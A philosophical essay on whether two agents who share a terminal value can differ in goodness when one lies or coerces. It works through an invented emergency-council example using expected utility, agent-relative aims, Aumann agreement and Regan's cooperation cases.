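# Shared terminal values and opposed conduct: can the agent who acts worse be the better one?

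## The puzzle and the terms it needs

An agent is anything that makes choices, and in most of what follows it is a person. Ethics and the theory of choice both distinguish terminal values from instrumental ones. An agent's terminal values are the things it wants for their own sake. Its instrumental values are the things it wants only because it expects them to bring about something else it wants. Two agents who share a terminal value can still fight each other because they disagree about what will promote it. One of them may lie, coerce people or do harm in such a fight, and the puzzle is whether the shared aim could still make that one the better agent.

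### Ana and Boris

Ana and Boris sit on a city's emergency council during an outbreak of a new disease. Each values only lives saved, and neither cares who saves them. Ana wants to close the city by force. She would lie to get the public to accept this, announcing a danger as certain when the council only suspects it. Boris wants to publish what the council knows and ask people to stay at home, and he blocks her.

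Which plan saves more lives depends on whether the disease spreads through the air, which neither of them knows. The closure saves 1,000 lives if it does and causes 200 deaths if it doesn't, say by cutting people off from ordinary medical care. The voluntary plan saves 300 lives either way. These figures include all lives saved or lost, even through the lie's later effect on public trust.

Write p for the probability that the disease is airborne. The expected number of lives saved by the closure is then

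1,000p − 200(1 − p) = 1,200p − 200.

This is more than 300 when p is above 5/12, or about 0.42. Ana believes p is 0.6, and Boris believes it is 0.2.

| Plan | If airborne | If not airborne | Ana expects (p = 0.6) | Boris expects (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure, with the lie | 1,000 saved | 200 lost | 520 saved | 40 saved |
| Voluntary plan | 300 saved | 300 saved | 300 saved | 300 saved |

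Doctors face the same kind of choice when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's rule, which is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill, and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. For the council, B is 1,000 − 300 = 700 and H is 300 + 200 = 500, which gives 5/12 again. Djulbegovic and colleagues also allow a decision-maker to weigh harms more heavily than benefits, which raises the threshold. A council member who gave H double weight would have a threshold of about 0.59 and would differ from Ana in values. Boris shares Ana's values and threshold, but his estimate of p is on the other side of it.

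The 2020 dispute over whether COVID-19 was airborne partly fits this pattern. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* recounts that the World Health Organization announced on Twitter on 28 March that it was not. Later that year, 239 scientists in 32 countries sent the organisation an open letter with evidence that smaller particles could infect people. The organisation replied that the evidence was unconvincing, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, an analysis of Canadian news coverage. We can explain the dispute without supposing that either side wanted more infections.

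### Terminal and instrumental values

Everyday language blurs the line between ends and means. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) observes that people use the same verb, "want", for saving the life of a sister with pneumonia and for giving her penicillin. But they want to give her penicillin only because they expect it to cure her. Someone who came to believe that the drug would kill her would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. The wish that she should live does not depend on any further effect in this way.

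Or it does not seem to. Suppose that saving her would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her sibling would then let her die, so the wish to save her looks conditional on its consequences after all. Yudkowsky's way out is to stop relying on English and describe a very simple decision system, built from four kinds of object that nobody may convert into one another. There are outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies) and actions (give penicillin, withhold it). A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, here 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. A conditional probability function gives, for each action, the probability of each outcome: with penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, and without it with probability 0.3. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of the utility of the outcome times its probability given the action:

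EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A).

Penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3, so the system gives the penicillin.

Terminal values belong to the utility function. The black hole is no longer a difficulty, because an outcome is a whole future, and "she recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" is just another outcome with very low utility. Instrumental values do not appear in the formula. They come in only when someone traces the causes between action and outcome and finds an intermediate step that usually leads to the thing valued. Yudkowsky treats such a step as a planning shortcut, which a sensible planner abandons wherever it stops leading to the goal. For example, a person who wants to drive to the shop wants to get into the car, but would not rip the door off with a steam shovel to do it.

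The formula assumes that a rational agent maximises expected utility. This is the prevailing theory of how to choose means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but it has rivals, which arose partly in response to risk aversion. A cautious person who values only lives might still prefer saving 300 people for certain to a gamble that would save 520 on average. To avoid this complication, Ana and Boris are both assumed to choose by the expected number of lives saved.

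They then have the same outcomes, actions and utility function, and differ only in the conditional probability function. Ana gives the closure a 0.6 probability of saving 1,000 lives and a 0.4 probability of losing 200. Boris gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If they exchanged beliefs, Boris would tell the lie and Ana would block him. Because Boris values only lives, his honesty is as instrumental as Ana's lie, which is awkward for anyone inclined to see him as the honest one. If he refused to lie whatever the value of p, he would either value something besides lives or accept a constraint, that is, a limit on what he may do even for a good end.

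Utility attaches to outcomes and expected utility to actions, so Ana's choice shows only that she gives the closure a high expected utility, not that she values closing cities in itself. She would drop the plan if she changed her mind about p. People often make the mistake of inferring someone's values directly from the action they choose. Yudkowsky's example is gun control, where opponents who both want fewer deaths, but disagree about whether a ban would achieve that, each conclude that the others are sociopaths. Ana could likewise conclude that Boris is content to let 220 people die, because she estimates that his plan would lead to 220 more deaths than hers.

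Mixing means with ends can also do damage when people specify a goal for an AI system. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note that reward functions, the scores an AI system learns to maximise, often combine people's terminal goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. In a simple example they construct, even a slight mixture leaves the system badly misaligned with what people wanted.

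Two agents with the same terminal value may obstruct each other if one thinks the other's plan is harmful, though this can seem odd. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, imagine a restaurant where every chef cares only about the restaurant's success. A chef who bakes a cake will leave the eggs where the others can find them and keep the counters clear, since the other dishes serve the same end. Boris looks like a chef who hides the eggs, but the chefs think one another's dishes are useful, whereas Boris thinks Ana's plan would be 260 lives worse than his own.

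Real people's terminal values are less clear than this pair's. We can look for them by asking what is good about the thing someone wants, then what is good about that, until the answer is that it just is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses this sort of questioning to explain goodness that does not derive from anything else. But the questions may have no clear end. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Terminal Value* says that nobody knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones, and that people cannot fully discover their own by introspection. So the example stipulates the pair's terminal values, which an observer of a real council would have to establish, probably with some difficulty.

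### What "better" and "worse" can mean

One agent can be better than another in effect, meaning that the world goes better for having that agent in it. An agent can also be better in character, meaning better in its motives and concerns, or safer to trust, meaning that other people would do well to give it power over them. An agent can easily be better in one of these senses and worse in another. A surgeon who operates only for fame may save more patients than a kind but clumsy colleague. Against theories that derive an act's rightness from the agent's motives, *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* points out that people can do the right thing from a vicious motive and the wrong thing from a virtuous one.

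Trust is a separate matter. D'Cruz (2020) lists three grounds for distrusting someone: doubts about the quality of their will, their integrity and their competence. Ana's love of human life addresses only the doubt about her will. Someone sure of that love could still refuse to take her word, given her readiness to lie, or refuse to rely on her estimate of p. Distrust of her competence might be limited to epidemiology, since D'Cruz notes that this kind of distrust may apply to only one domain.

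"Acts worse" is just as loose. It may mean that an agent uses means that are ordinarily wrong, and Ana plainly acts worse in this sense because she lies and uses force. It may mean that the agent's act has the worse expected result, which depends on whose probabilities one uses. At Ana's 0.6, Boris acts worse by 220 lives, and at his 0.2, Ana acts worse by 260. An outsider who put p at 0.5 would expect the closure to save 400 and would side with her. Or it may mean that the act has the worse actual result, which can depend heavily on luck. If the disease turns out to be airborne, Boris's veto has led to 700 more deaths, and if not, it has saved 500 lives.

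Some combinations of these senses make the puzzle trivial. If "acts worse" refers to means and "better" to effect, the agent who acts worse can be better whenever the lie works. If "acts worse" refers to the actual result and "better" to effect in this one affair, the answer is no by definition. The puzzle is difficult when someone claims that the agent who uses worse means has the better character or is safer to trust, because the lie looks like evidence about the agent's character and trustworthiness.

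### Why an equal value cannot rank its holders

There is a short argument that neither of them can be better:

1. An agent is as good as what it ultimately values.
2. Ana and Boris ultimately value the same thing.
3. So neither is a better agent than the other.

The opening premise has a long history. In *The City of God*, Augustine defined a people as a group of reasonable beings who agree on what they love, and held that the higher the things a people loves, the better the people. He was ranking peoples, but the idea applies fairly easily to persons. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder defend a related view in their book *In Praise of Desire*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that to have good will is to desire the right ends for their own sake, conceived in the right way, and that a person is virtuous if they have significant good will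 and no ill will. On their account, Huckleberry Finn deserves praise for protecting Jim from the slave-catchers, even though he believes Jim is another person's property, provided that he is moved by a desire that everybody be treated with respect.

The argument is valid. If an agent's goodness depends only on what the agent ultimately values, then agents with the same ultimate values are equally good. But this does not support the conclusion that Ana is better, because the value she shares with Boris counts equally for both of them. It only defends her against the charge that she is worse because she wants something worse. She also cannot claim separate credit for the instrumental value of the closure. That value comes from the lives, and, as the short article *Terminal vs instrumental* warns, adding up instrumental values risks counting the same good twice.

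A factor that two cases share cannot explain the difference between them, but it can change how much the other factors count. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses an example inspired by Kant: happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. Shelly Kagan gave the name "additive fallacy" to arguments that overlook such interactions, and Brown traces the error to a naive way of summing values that counts overlapping parts twice. Similarly, a lie told to save lives may count against a person less than a lie told to win an election. The value Ana and Boris share could therefore soften the judgment on Ana's lie, but the lie, or some other difference between them, would still determine how they rank. A verdict on two people who both want to save lives also might not hold for two people who share a vicious aim.

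Anyone who thinks that Ana is the better agent although she acts worse therefore needs a further premise. It might concern results, if her plan saved more people or had the better prospect of doing so. It might concern how much each agent cares, since perhaps two people can value the same thing to different degrees, and the word "significant" in Arpaly and Schroeder's account of virtue leaves room for this. A defender could argue instead that the emergency justified means that would ordinarily be wrong. Or the premise might concern openness to correction. Each of these could favour Boris just as well, and openness to correction perhaps more readily than the rest. By her own value Ana ought to give up the closure as soon as good evidence puts p below 5/12, but having that value does not settle whether she would do so after telling the whole city that the danger was certain.

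## What it means for two agents to share a terminal value

By stipulation, Ana and Boris have the same single terminal value. People usually mean something looser when they say that real opponents "want the same thing". Each opponent may want the thing for themselves, or they may share one value but differ over another. They may also use one word for different things, or want the same thing with unequal strength.

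### The same aim and the same formula

In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant argued that the universal desire for happiness could not serve as a universal moral law, as some writers had concluded, because each person wants their own happiness and acting on that desire would lead to conflict. He compared it to the pledge that Francis I of France supposedly made to the Emperor Charles V: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also." Both wanted Milan, and they fought over it in the 1520s and 1530s. *Quote* (O'Toole, 2017), a post to a mailing list on American dialect, reports a version from 1853 that gives the joke to Charles and makes the point plainer: "he wants it for himself and so do I".

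An aim like "that I rule Milan" is agent-relative, because it refers to whoever holds it. An aim is agent-neutral if we can state it without mentioning its holder, as with "fewest deaths". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the distinction, as Thomas Nagel drew it, with someone who has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. The principle behind this might be "if an act will make someone happy, then p has reason to promote it", where p can be anyone. The condition doesn't mention p, so the reason is agent-neutral, and p would have as much reason to phone a stranger if that produced as much happiness. Or the principle might be "if an act will make p's friend happy, then p has reason to promote it", which is agent-relative. Derek Parfit, who introduced the two terms in 1984, said that agent-neutral moral theories give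 everyone common aims and agent-relative ones give different people different aims. By this standard Francis and Charles have no common aim, because the formula they share picks out a different outcome for each of them.

Parfit added that people with a common aim may still be in different causal positions. If only Boris has a veto, only he can have a reason to use it, but this doesn't make his aim agent-relative.

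A simple way to test whether two agents' ends conflict is to describe some outcomes in full, with everybody named, and ask both agents to rank them, because the ranking matters more than how they word their ends. Charles ranks "Charles rules Milan" above "Francis rules Milan", and Francis does the reverse, so their utility functions are opposed. Aristotle made much the same point in Book 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he said that people are of one mind only when they want a thing "in the same hands". One of his examples of agreement is a city whose citizens all thought that Pittacus should rule, when Pittacus was willing to. Pittacus may have wanted "that I rule" while the citizens wanted "that Pittacus rule", but they ranked the outcomes alike, so their ends did not conflict.

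The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Probability Theory* (2003), took the Milan pattern to be typical of human relations. He used loss functions, which are utility functions with the sign reversed, so lower is better. He claimed that people with similar loss functions want the same thing and so compete for it. People with different ones get along because each can give something the other wants, and his example was insurance. He thought that prior probabilities, which people hold before seeing the evidence, work the opposite way. People with similar priors get along, and he blamed radically different priors for all the religious wars.

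Davis (2023) replied to the claim about loss functions in *We Are Less Wrong than E. T. Jaynes on Loss Functions in Human Society*, posted on the forum LessWrong. Davis wrote that the claim looks self-evidently wrong to the forum's regular readers because they and Jaynes make different unstated assumptions about what the functions range over. The agent those readers typically imagine is a superintelligent machine that wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible and doesn't care who makes them. Jaynes seems to have had in mind creatures that eat to satisfy their own hunger. If all goals were of this kind, agents with similar goals would compete. But Davis pointed out that even humans sometimes have goals outside themselves, and that such goals are better served when more agents hold them.

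One commenter answered that Jaynes was writing about humans, not agents in general. That is fair, but it doesn't defend the whole claim, because Jaynes also said that mutually advantageous trade is possible only between parties with very different loss functions. Another commenter imagined one person with two right shoes and another with two left shoes. If each wants only wearable pairs, and only for themselves, both gain by swapping one shoe. *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* calls it a basic tenet of economics that joint gains from trade arise from differences between the parties, and here a difference in what they own is enough.

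So agents with the same agent-relative formula need not fight unless what they want is scarce or, like Milan, can belong to only one of them. Agents who share an agent-neutral aim can still fight. Ana and Boris have the same loss function and quarrel because their probabilities differ, so they fit the other half of Jaynes's passage better.

### One value in common, or all of them

Clara also sits on the council. She agrees with Ana that p, the probability that the disease is airborne, is 0.6. She values lives as Ana does, but she also dislikes lying for its own sake. We can write the utility function of all three councillors as

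U = V + kX.

V is the number of lives saved. X is 1 if the council tells no lie and 0 if it tells one, and k is the number of lives the councillor would give up to keep the council from lying. V already includes the lie's effect on public trust, so k measures only the councillor's dislike of lying itself. k is 0 for Ana and Boris and, say, 250 for Clara.

| | Ana | Boris | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
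| Probability that the disease is airborne | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight on honesty (k) | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Expected utility of the closure, with the lie | 520 | 40 | 520 |
| Expected utility of the voluntary plan | 300 | 300 | 550 |
| Would favour the closure if p were above | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.625 |

Clara votes with Boris although she has Ana's beliefs. An observer who saw only the vote couldn't tell their reasons apart, but might be able to after seeing how they respond to new evidence. Boris would change sides once p passed 5/12, but Clara would do so only once 1,200p − 200 exceeded 300 + k, that is, once p exceeded (500 + k)/1,200, which is 0.625 for her k. If her k were above 700, no evidence about the disease would change her vote, because even a closure that was certain to save 1,000 people would score lower than the voluntary plan.

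Ana and Clara have the same V and the same beliefs, but they put different weights, k, on honesty. If a plan that involves a lie saves D more lives in expectation than the honest plan, each of them will choose it when D is greater than her own k. They therefore disagree only when D is between their two weights. Here D is 220, which is between Ana's weight of 0 and Clara's of 250. If p were 0.9, D would be 580 and Clara would vote with Ana. People who share one important value can therefore cooperate for a long time and then disagree over a case where the options are close on that value and far apart on another.

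X could equally be something less admirable, such as the councillor's own career. Adding the two terms is also a simplification, since values may interact. But the example is enough to show that the short argument that neither Ana nor Boris can be the better agent applies only to agents who share everything they ultimately value, whereas Ana and Clara share only V.

### The same word

Abraham Lincoln said in his *Address at Sanitary Fair in Baltimore* (1864) that Americans all declared for liberty without meaning the same thing by it. Some meant that each man could do as he pleased with himself and the product of his labour, while others meant that some men could do as they pleased with other men and the product of those men's labour. In his fable, a shepherd drives a wolf from a sheep's throat, and the sheep thanks him as a liberator while the wolf denounces him as the destroyer of liberty.

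The sheep and the wolf may agree on the definition of "liberty", although Lincoln concluded that they do not. The legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum argued in a 1967 article that freedom is always of someone, from something, to do or become something. The sheep wants to be free from the wolf, and the wolf wants to be free from the shepherd. They could agree completely about what freedom is and each want it for himself, like Francis and Charles.

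The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes a driver who turns towards a tobacco shop because she is addicted to cigarettes, although the detour will probably make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about. Nobody is stopping her from going anywhere, so she has negative liberty, which is the absence of external obstacles. She lacks positive liberty, or control over her own life, because she is failing to master a craving she would rather be rid of. If we add two friends who both want her to be free, one might leave the road open while the other would close the shop. Both would call their goal her freedom, but only the second counts the craving as an obstacle to it.

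Two agents can also mean different things by "the good of the people." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers may identify people's true interests with what those people would want if they were as rational and wise as the rulers. One minister might mean what people actually want, and another what they would want if they were wiser. Both could sincerely support the same policy until the public voted it down. The first would then have a reason to withdraw it, while the second might see the vote as proof that the public needed guidance.

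*Negative and Positive Freedom* (2016), a set of online notes on MacCallum's article, distinguishes controversies about the nature of freedom, about how attaining it affects other social benefits, about its rank among those benefits, and about how particular policies affect it. Only the first kind is about the content of the aim. Two people who rank freedom differently may have the same aim with a different k, and two people who disagree about a policy's effects may differ only in their beliefs, as Ana and Boris do.

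People probably overestimate how often they share an aim with others who use the same words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected judgments about the similarity and features of things, and inferred that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings. Participants tended to believe, wrongly, that other people shared their meaning. The meaning of "freedom" probably varies at least as much as that of ordinary nouns.

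Evidence from political language is harder to interpret. In *When Words Divide*, Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich (2026) studied 850 political words in left-leaning and right-leaning American Reddit forums between 2008 and 2023. They represented each word by the words that tend to occur near it, and measured the distance between its left-wing and right-wing versions in eleven successive periods. The distance grew for 119 words and shrank for only 5, while most of the others had no clear trend. For "lockdown", the distance was large over the whole period. Its closest neighbours included "mandates", "curfews" and "draconian" on the right, and "precautions", "distancing" and "hospitalizations" on the left.

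But two people can agree exactly on what a lockdown is and still talk about different effects of it. *Evolving linguistic divergence on polarizing social media* (2023) reports hand annotations of words from American tweets. In the cases tested, the two sides used existing senses in different proportions, and the annotations did not show meanings drifting apart. A better test is to ask each speaker to describe the outcome they want without using the disputed word.

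### Wanting it equally

It sounds sensible to ask whether Ana cares more about saving lives than Boris does. For agents with only one value, however, the question has no clear meaning. Choices fix a utility function only up to its scale and starting point. If U describes an agent's choices, then so does

U′ = aU + b

for any positive number a and any number b, because the expected utility of every option changes in the same way and their order stays the same. Ana's function might give one point per life and Boris's a thousand points per life. Boris would still never make a choice that he wouldn't have made with Ana's function and his own beliefs.

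This lets us stretch or shift a utility function but not bend it. A cautious councillor might value only lives but give each additional life less weight than the one before. If her utility were the square root of V + 200, at Ana's p of 0.6 the closure would score about 20.8 and the voluntary plan about 22.4. She would oppose Ana even though both cared only about lives and held the same beliefs. We assume that Ana and Boris don't differ in this way.

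The strength of an agent's terminal value has meaning only relative to other values she might give up for it. Suppose Ana and Clara also value their leisure. Ana would give up 100 hours of it to save one more life in expectation, and Clara would give up 500, so Clara cares more about lives relative to leisure. But Ana would tell a lie to save one more life in expectation, and Clara would do so only to save more than 250, so Ana cares more about lives relative to honesty. There may be no further fact about which of them cares more overall. Even the comparison with leisure is ambiguous, because Clara may enjoy her free time less.

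Even if one person can long for something more intensely than another, the difference would not affect what agents with a single value choose, and an observer would need some other way to measure it. Anyone defending Ana on the ground that she cares more than Boris would therefore first have to give the pair a second value, which the original example rules out.

### Refusing a means

Clara's dislike of lying is one of her terminal values, because it has its own term in her utility function. Not everyone would describe a refusal to lie as a terminal value. Parfit holds that moral principles give people aims, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this view is controversial, because some theories treat certain principles as constraints on how people may pursue their ends. A fourth councillor, Dmitri, could treat honesty as such a constraint. He could have Ana's beliefs and exactly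 her utility function, but rule out every plan that includes a lie before choosing the best of the rest.

A single refusal doesn't distinguish Clara from Dmitri, but higher stakes would. Clara gives in once the lie would save more than 250 additional lives, whereas Dmitri doesn't give in at any number. Making Clara's k infinite would not make her equivalent to Dmitri, because she would then sacrifice any number of lives for a slightly smaller chance that the council lies, which Dmitri's constraint doesn't require.

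It also matters whose lies an agent minds. Clara minds any lie by the council, so she has a reason to block Ana. A councillor who minded only her own lying would refuse to make the false announcement herself, but would have no reason from this value to stop Ana from making it. With p at 0.6 she might even be relieved if Ana did. *Agent relative value*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, connects this with a division between moral theories. Deontological theories, which typically forbid some acts even when they would have the best results, use agent-relative principles, and consequentialist theories don't. As a terminal value, "that I do not lie" has the same form as "that I rule Milan", but it causes less conflict because one person's honesty doesn't usually prevent anyone else's.

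Kant imagined a man whose ruler orders him, on pain of immediate execution, to give false evidence against an honourable person. The man might not dare to say he would refuse, but he must admit that he could. If he did refuse, we could say that he valued truthful testimony above his own life. Kant would have rejected this description, because he held that the moral law determines the will by its form, not through any object the person wants. The example also doesn't isolate an objection to lying as a means, because the false evidence is meant to destroy an innocent man, and someone might refuse to give it simply for that man's sake.

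Such refusals, justified or not, make complete sharing rarer than it looks. Clara and Dmitri, unlike Boris, already have the same beliefs as Ana and still oppose her. Members of a political movement who disagree about violence may all want the same government. If avoiding violence is a terminal value for some of them, the members do not share all their ends. If those members instead treat it as a constraint on how they pursue their ends, the whole movement may share every end, and evidence that violence works would still not resolve the disagreement.

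## How agents with the same ends come to oppose each other

Agents who share all their terminal values rank every fully described outcome in the same order, provided that those values are agent-neutral and no agent accepts a constraint the others reject. They can still block each other or bring about a result they all regret. Ana and Boris do so because their beliefs differ. Agents who agree about the outside world may also fail to coordinate. A group in which any member can act alone will tend to act on the judgment of its most mistaken member.

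### Different beliefs

Disagreements like Ana and Boris's are more puzzling than they look. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those updated probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they have learned different things and haven't told each other their evidence. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

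Aumann's illustration uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Each person tosses it once in private. If one sees heads and the other tails, the first gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss and the second gives it 1/3. Once they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. The exchange takes longer if neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin. Three heads in four tosses also lead to 2/3, and three tails in four to 1/3, so neither can tell how much evidence is behind the other's number. By Aumann's theorem, they would keep announcing and revising their numbers until the numbers matched.

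To prove this, let P be the set of situations that the pair's common knowledge leaves open. We can divide P into the smaller sets that the first person could tell apart on her own evidence. Her probability for the event is common knowledge, so it must be the same number, q₁, in every smaller set. The probability of the event given P is an average of these probabilities, so it is also q₁. If we divide P by the second person's evidence instead, the same reasoning gives q₂. Both numbers are the probability of the same event given P, under the same prior, so they are equal.

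Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still reasonably disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely situations in which one person's probability is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3. They can keep these probabilities because one of them is unsure whether the other knows both.

Economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), put this more plainly, describing another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. On this view, Boris doesn't need to see Ana's data, because her 0.6 is evidence of what the data contain.

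*The Complexity of Agreement*, a 2004 paper by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, proves that the necessary conversation need not be prohibitively long. If two people with a common prior want their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1 to come within ε of each other, with a chance of failure no greater than δ, then on the order of 1/(δε²) messages is enough, even if each message is only two bits long. For a gap of 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, that is 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. The bound doesn't depend on how much the two people know. They may still both be wrong when they agree.

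Real conversations don't go like this. Aaronson imagines Bob, who thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice, who thinks there is a 90% chance. If both meet the theorem's conditions, then after telling Bob her number, Alice should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, though he might go to 85% or 95%. Hardly anyone who states an opinion expects the listener to defer that much.

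So real disputants must fail to meet some of the conditions. They may be biased in how they handle evidence, or suspect each other of bias. Aumann thought this might explain why people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, and he reported a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard unpleasant information. Aaronson considered a long list of such explanations and concluded that the fundamental one is that people don't have a common prior.

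Someone who believes in common priors can ask what made two people's priors differ. If it was a teacher or a career, the two presumably had the same prior before that and should treat that influence as one more thing that happened to them. Cowen and Hanson extend this reasoning as far back as genes. Aaronson replies that Sunday school teachers are partly setting the priors of five-year-olds, who aren't updating a shared prior over possible religions. He adds that working out what we would believe with someone else's prior is very different from adopting that prior.

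This seems right about religion, but it may be a weaker excuse in a narrow factual dispute. A doctor trained on infections that spread by droplets and a physicist who studies aerosols might start with very different estimates of the probability that a new disease is airborne. If both know that the difference comes from their training, each has some reason to move towards the other's estimate, though this doesn't settle how far.

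Disputants also have to believe each other. In Aumann's account, probabilities become common knowledge when two people tell each other their numbers and trust each other. If Ana and Boris had the same prior as well as the same value, she would gain nothing by misleading him, because a better-informed Boris would want what she wants. With different priors, Boris could hear all her evidence and still put p below 5/12, and she could then expect to save more lives by overstating the evidence. Boris can see this and will discount what she tells him. A difference in priors can therefore destroy the trust the pair need to learn from each other, even when neither doubts what the other ultimately wants.

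### How much opposition is factual

Perhaps differences in belief explain most of the opposition that people describe as moral. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) held that even a society of "saintly anarchists", who had no conflicts about ultimate purpose, would have no political problems. Where people agree on ends, he wrote, the only questions left are about means, and experts or machines could settle these like arguments between engineers or doctors. He was describing what someone would have to believe to think that all political problems could become technical ones, and he didn't himself believe that people agree on ends.

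The economist Milton Friedman judged that when disinterested citizens in Western countries, especially the United States, disagree about economic policy, they do so mostly because they predict different consequences. Progress in economics could in principle remove such disagreements. "Disinterested" excludes everyone who expects to gain or lose personally from the policy, so Friedman's judgment could be correct about the people it covers and still leave out much of actual politics.

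Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, accept that much apparent moral disagreement is empirical. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect it to have different effects on society. But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people therefore have the same underlying values. They give four reasons why present agreement is weak evidence that future people will converge on an accurate view of what is good.

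People agree on goods like health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may hide different ultimate values. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure diseases. As people gain the power to aim at exactly what they value, these two may come to want different things. Pursuing only pleasure might lead to a uniform state of bliss in which people have few preferences left to satisfy. People may also agree because they have reasons to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation against polygamy and the Church gave it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more. Finally,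 two people can agree on the most important improvements to the world and disagree about lesser ones.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to remove many factual errors and plain mistakes in reasoning. But they don't expect everyone to converge, because people could start from different values, choose different ways of reflecting, or decline to act on what they conclude.

These reasons are compatible with Friedman's judgment. If most policies concern goods that are useful for almost any purpose, then most policy disputes might well be about predictions, even among people whose terminal values differ greatly. But then we can't infer from a factual dispute that the two sides share terminal values. Two officials might argue only about which vaccine works better, even though one wants people to be happy and the other wants them to be fit for war.

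In 2018 the blogger Scott Alexander drew a related contrast in Slate Star Codex's *Conflict Vs. Mistake*. In his account, mistake theorists treat politics like medicine. The state is ill and everyone wants to cure it, but the doctors disagree over the diagnosis, so they need evidence and open debate. Conflict theorists treat politics as a war between groups with opposed interests, where debate achieves little and the weak have to organise. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Conflict vs Mistake* frames the contrast as whether people are bad at achieving common goals or have adversaries whose goals are incompatible with theirs.

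Mistake theory and conflict theory each have an easy and a hard version. An easy mistake theorist blames stupid people for simple errors, while a hard one thinks the questions are difficult, as with the minimum wage, where studies conflict. An easy conflict theorist blames villains, while a hard one sees a clash between understandable worldviews. In Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), Alexander explained that he had deliberately caricatured both theories to mark the two ends of a scale.

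Alexander later argued against simple forms of conflict theory in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*. Someone who earns $1 million a year would save $50,000 from a tax cut worth 5% of income. But if a million others are already campaigning for the cut, joining them would hardly change its chances, so a selfish person would stay at home. He also observed that when the United States capped a tax deduction in 2017, many well-paid professionals lost about 5% of their salaries but barely protested. People fight much harder over vaccines, where almost nobody on either side gains anything material from being wrong.

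This is a good argument against explaining politics by material interests, although Alexander chose the examples and allows that some disputes over taxes, unions and health care may be about money. It doesn't count against the hard conflict theorist's view that people want different kinds of society. Alexander thinks people adopt positions that make them feel good about themselves and their group, and then look for reasons to support them. A vaccine dispute of this kind can involve different ends even though it looks factual and each side sincerely believes its claims. If some disputants also want to see the experts humiliated, they have an end the experts don't share. We would have to find another source of bias for agents who shared all their ends.

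The contrast also conflates why people disagree with how they treat each other. Ana is a mistake theorist about Boris, since she thinks he is honestly mistaken, but she is still prepared to override him because people would die while they argued. Berlin's claim that only technical questions remain once people agree on ends overlooks the same problem. An expert might eventually settle the value of p, but until then somebody has to decide whose estimate the city acts on, and two people who both want only to save lives can fight bitterly over that.

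### When everyone agrees about the world

Two agents who share their values, and all their beliefs except those about each other's choices, may still do worse than they could have. Game theorists study this in common-interest games, where any given outcome is worth the same to every player.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, describes two agents called Whiff and Poof. Each has a button, and neither can influence whether the other pushes. The value of the resulting world depends on both choices:

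| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Regan uses the case to test act-utilitarianism, on which an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would have had better consequences, given the circumstances, including what the other agent does. If both push, each acts rightly, because not pushing would have reduced the result from 10 units to 0. If neither pushes, each also acts rightly, because pushing would have reduced it from 6 to 0. Both agents can therefore do what the theory requires and still end up 4 units short of the best result. Regan argues that the best pattern of acts always satisfies act-utilitarianism, but that a worse pattern can satisfy it too.

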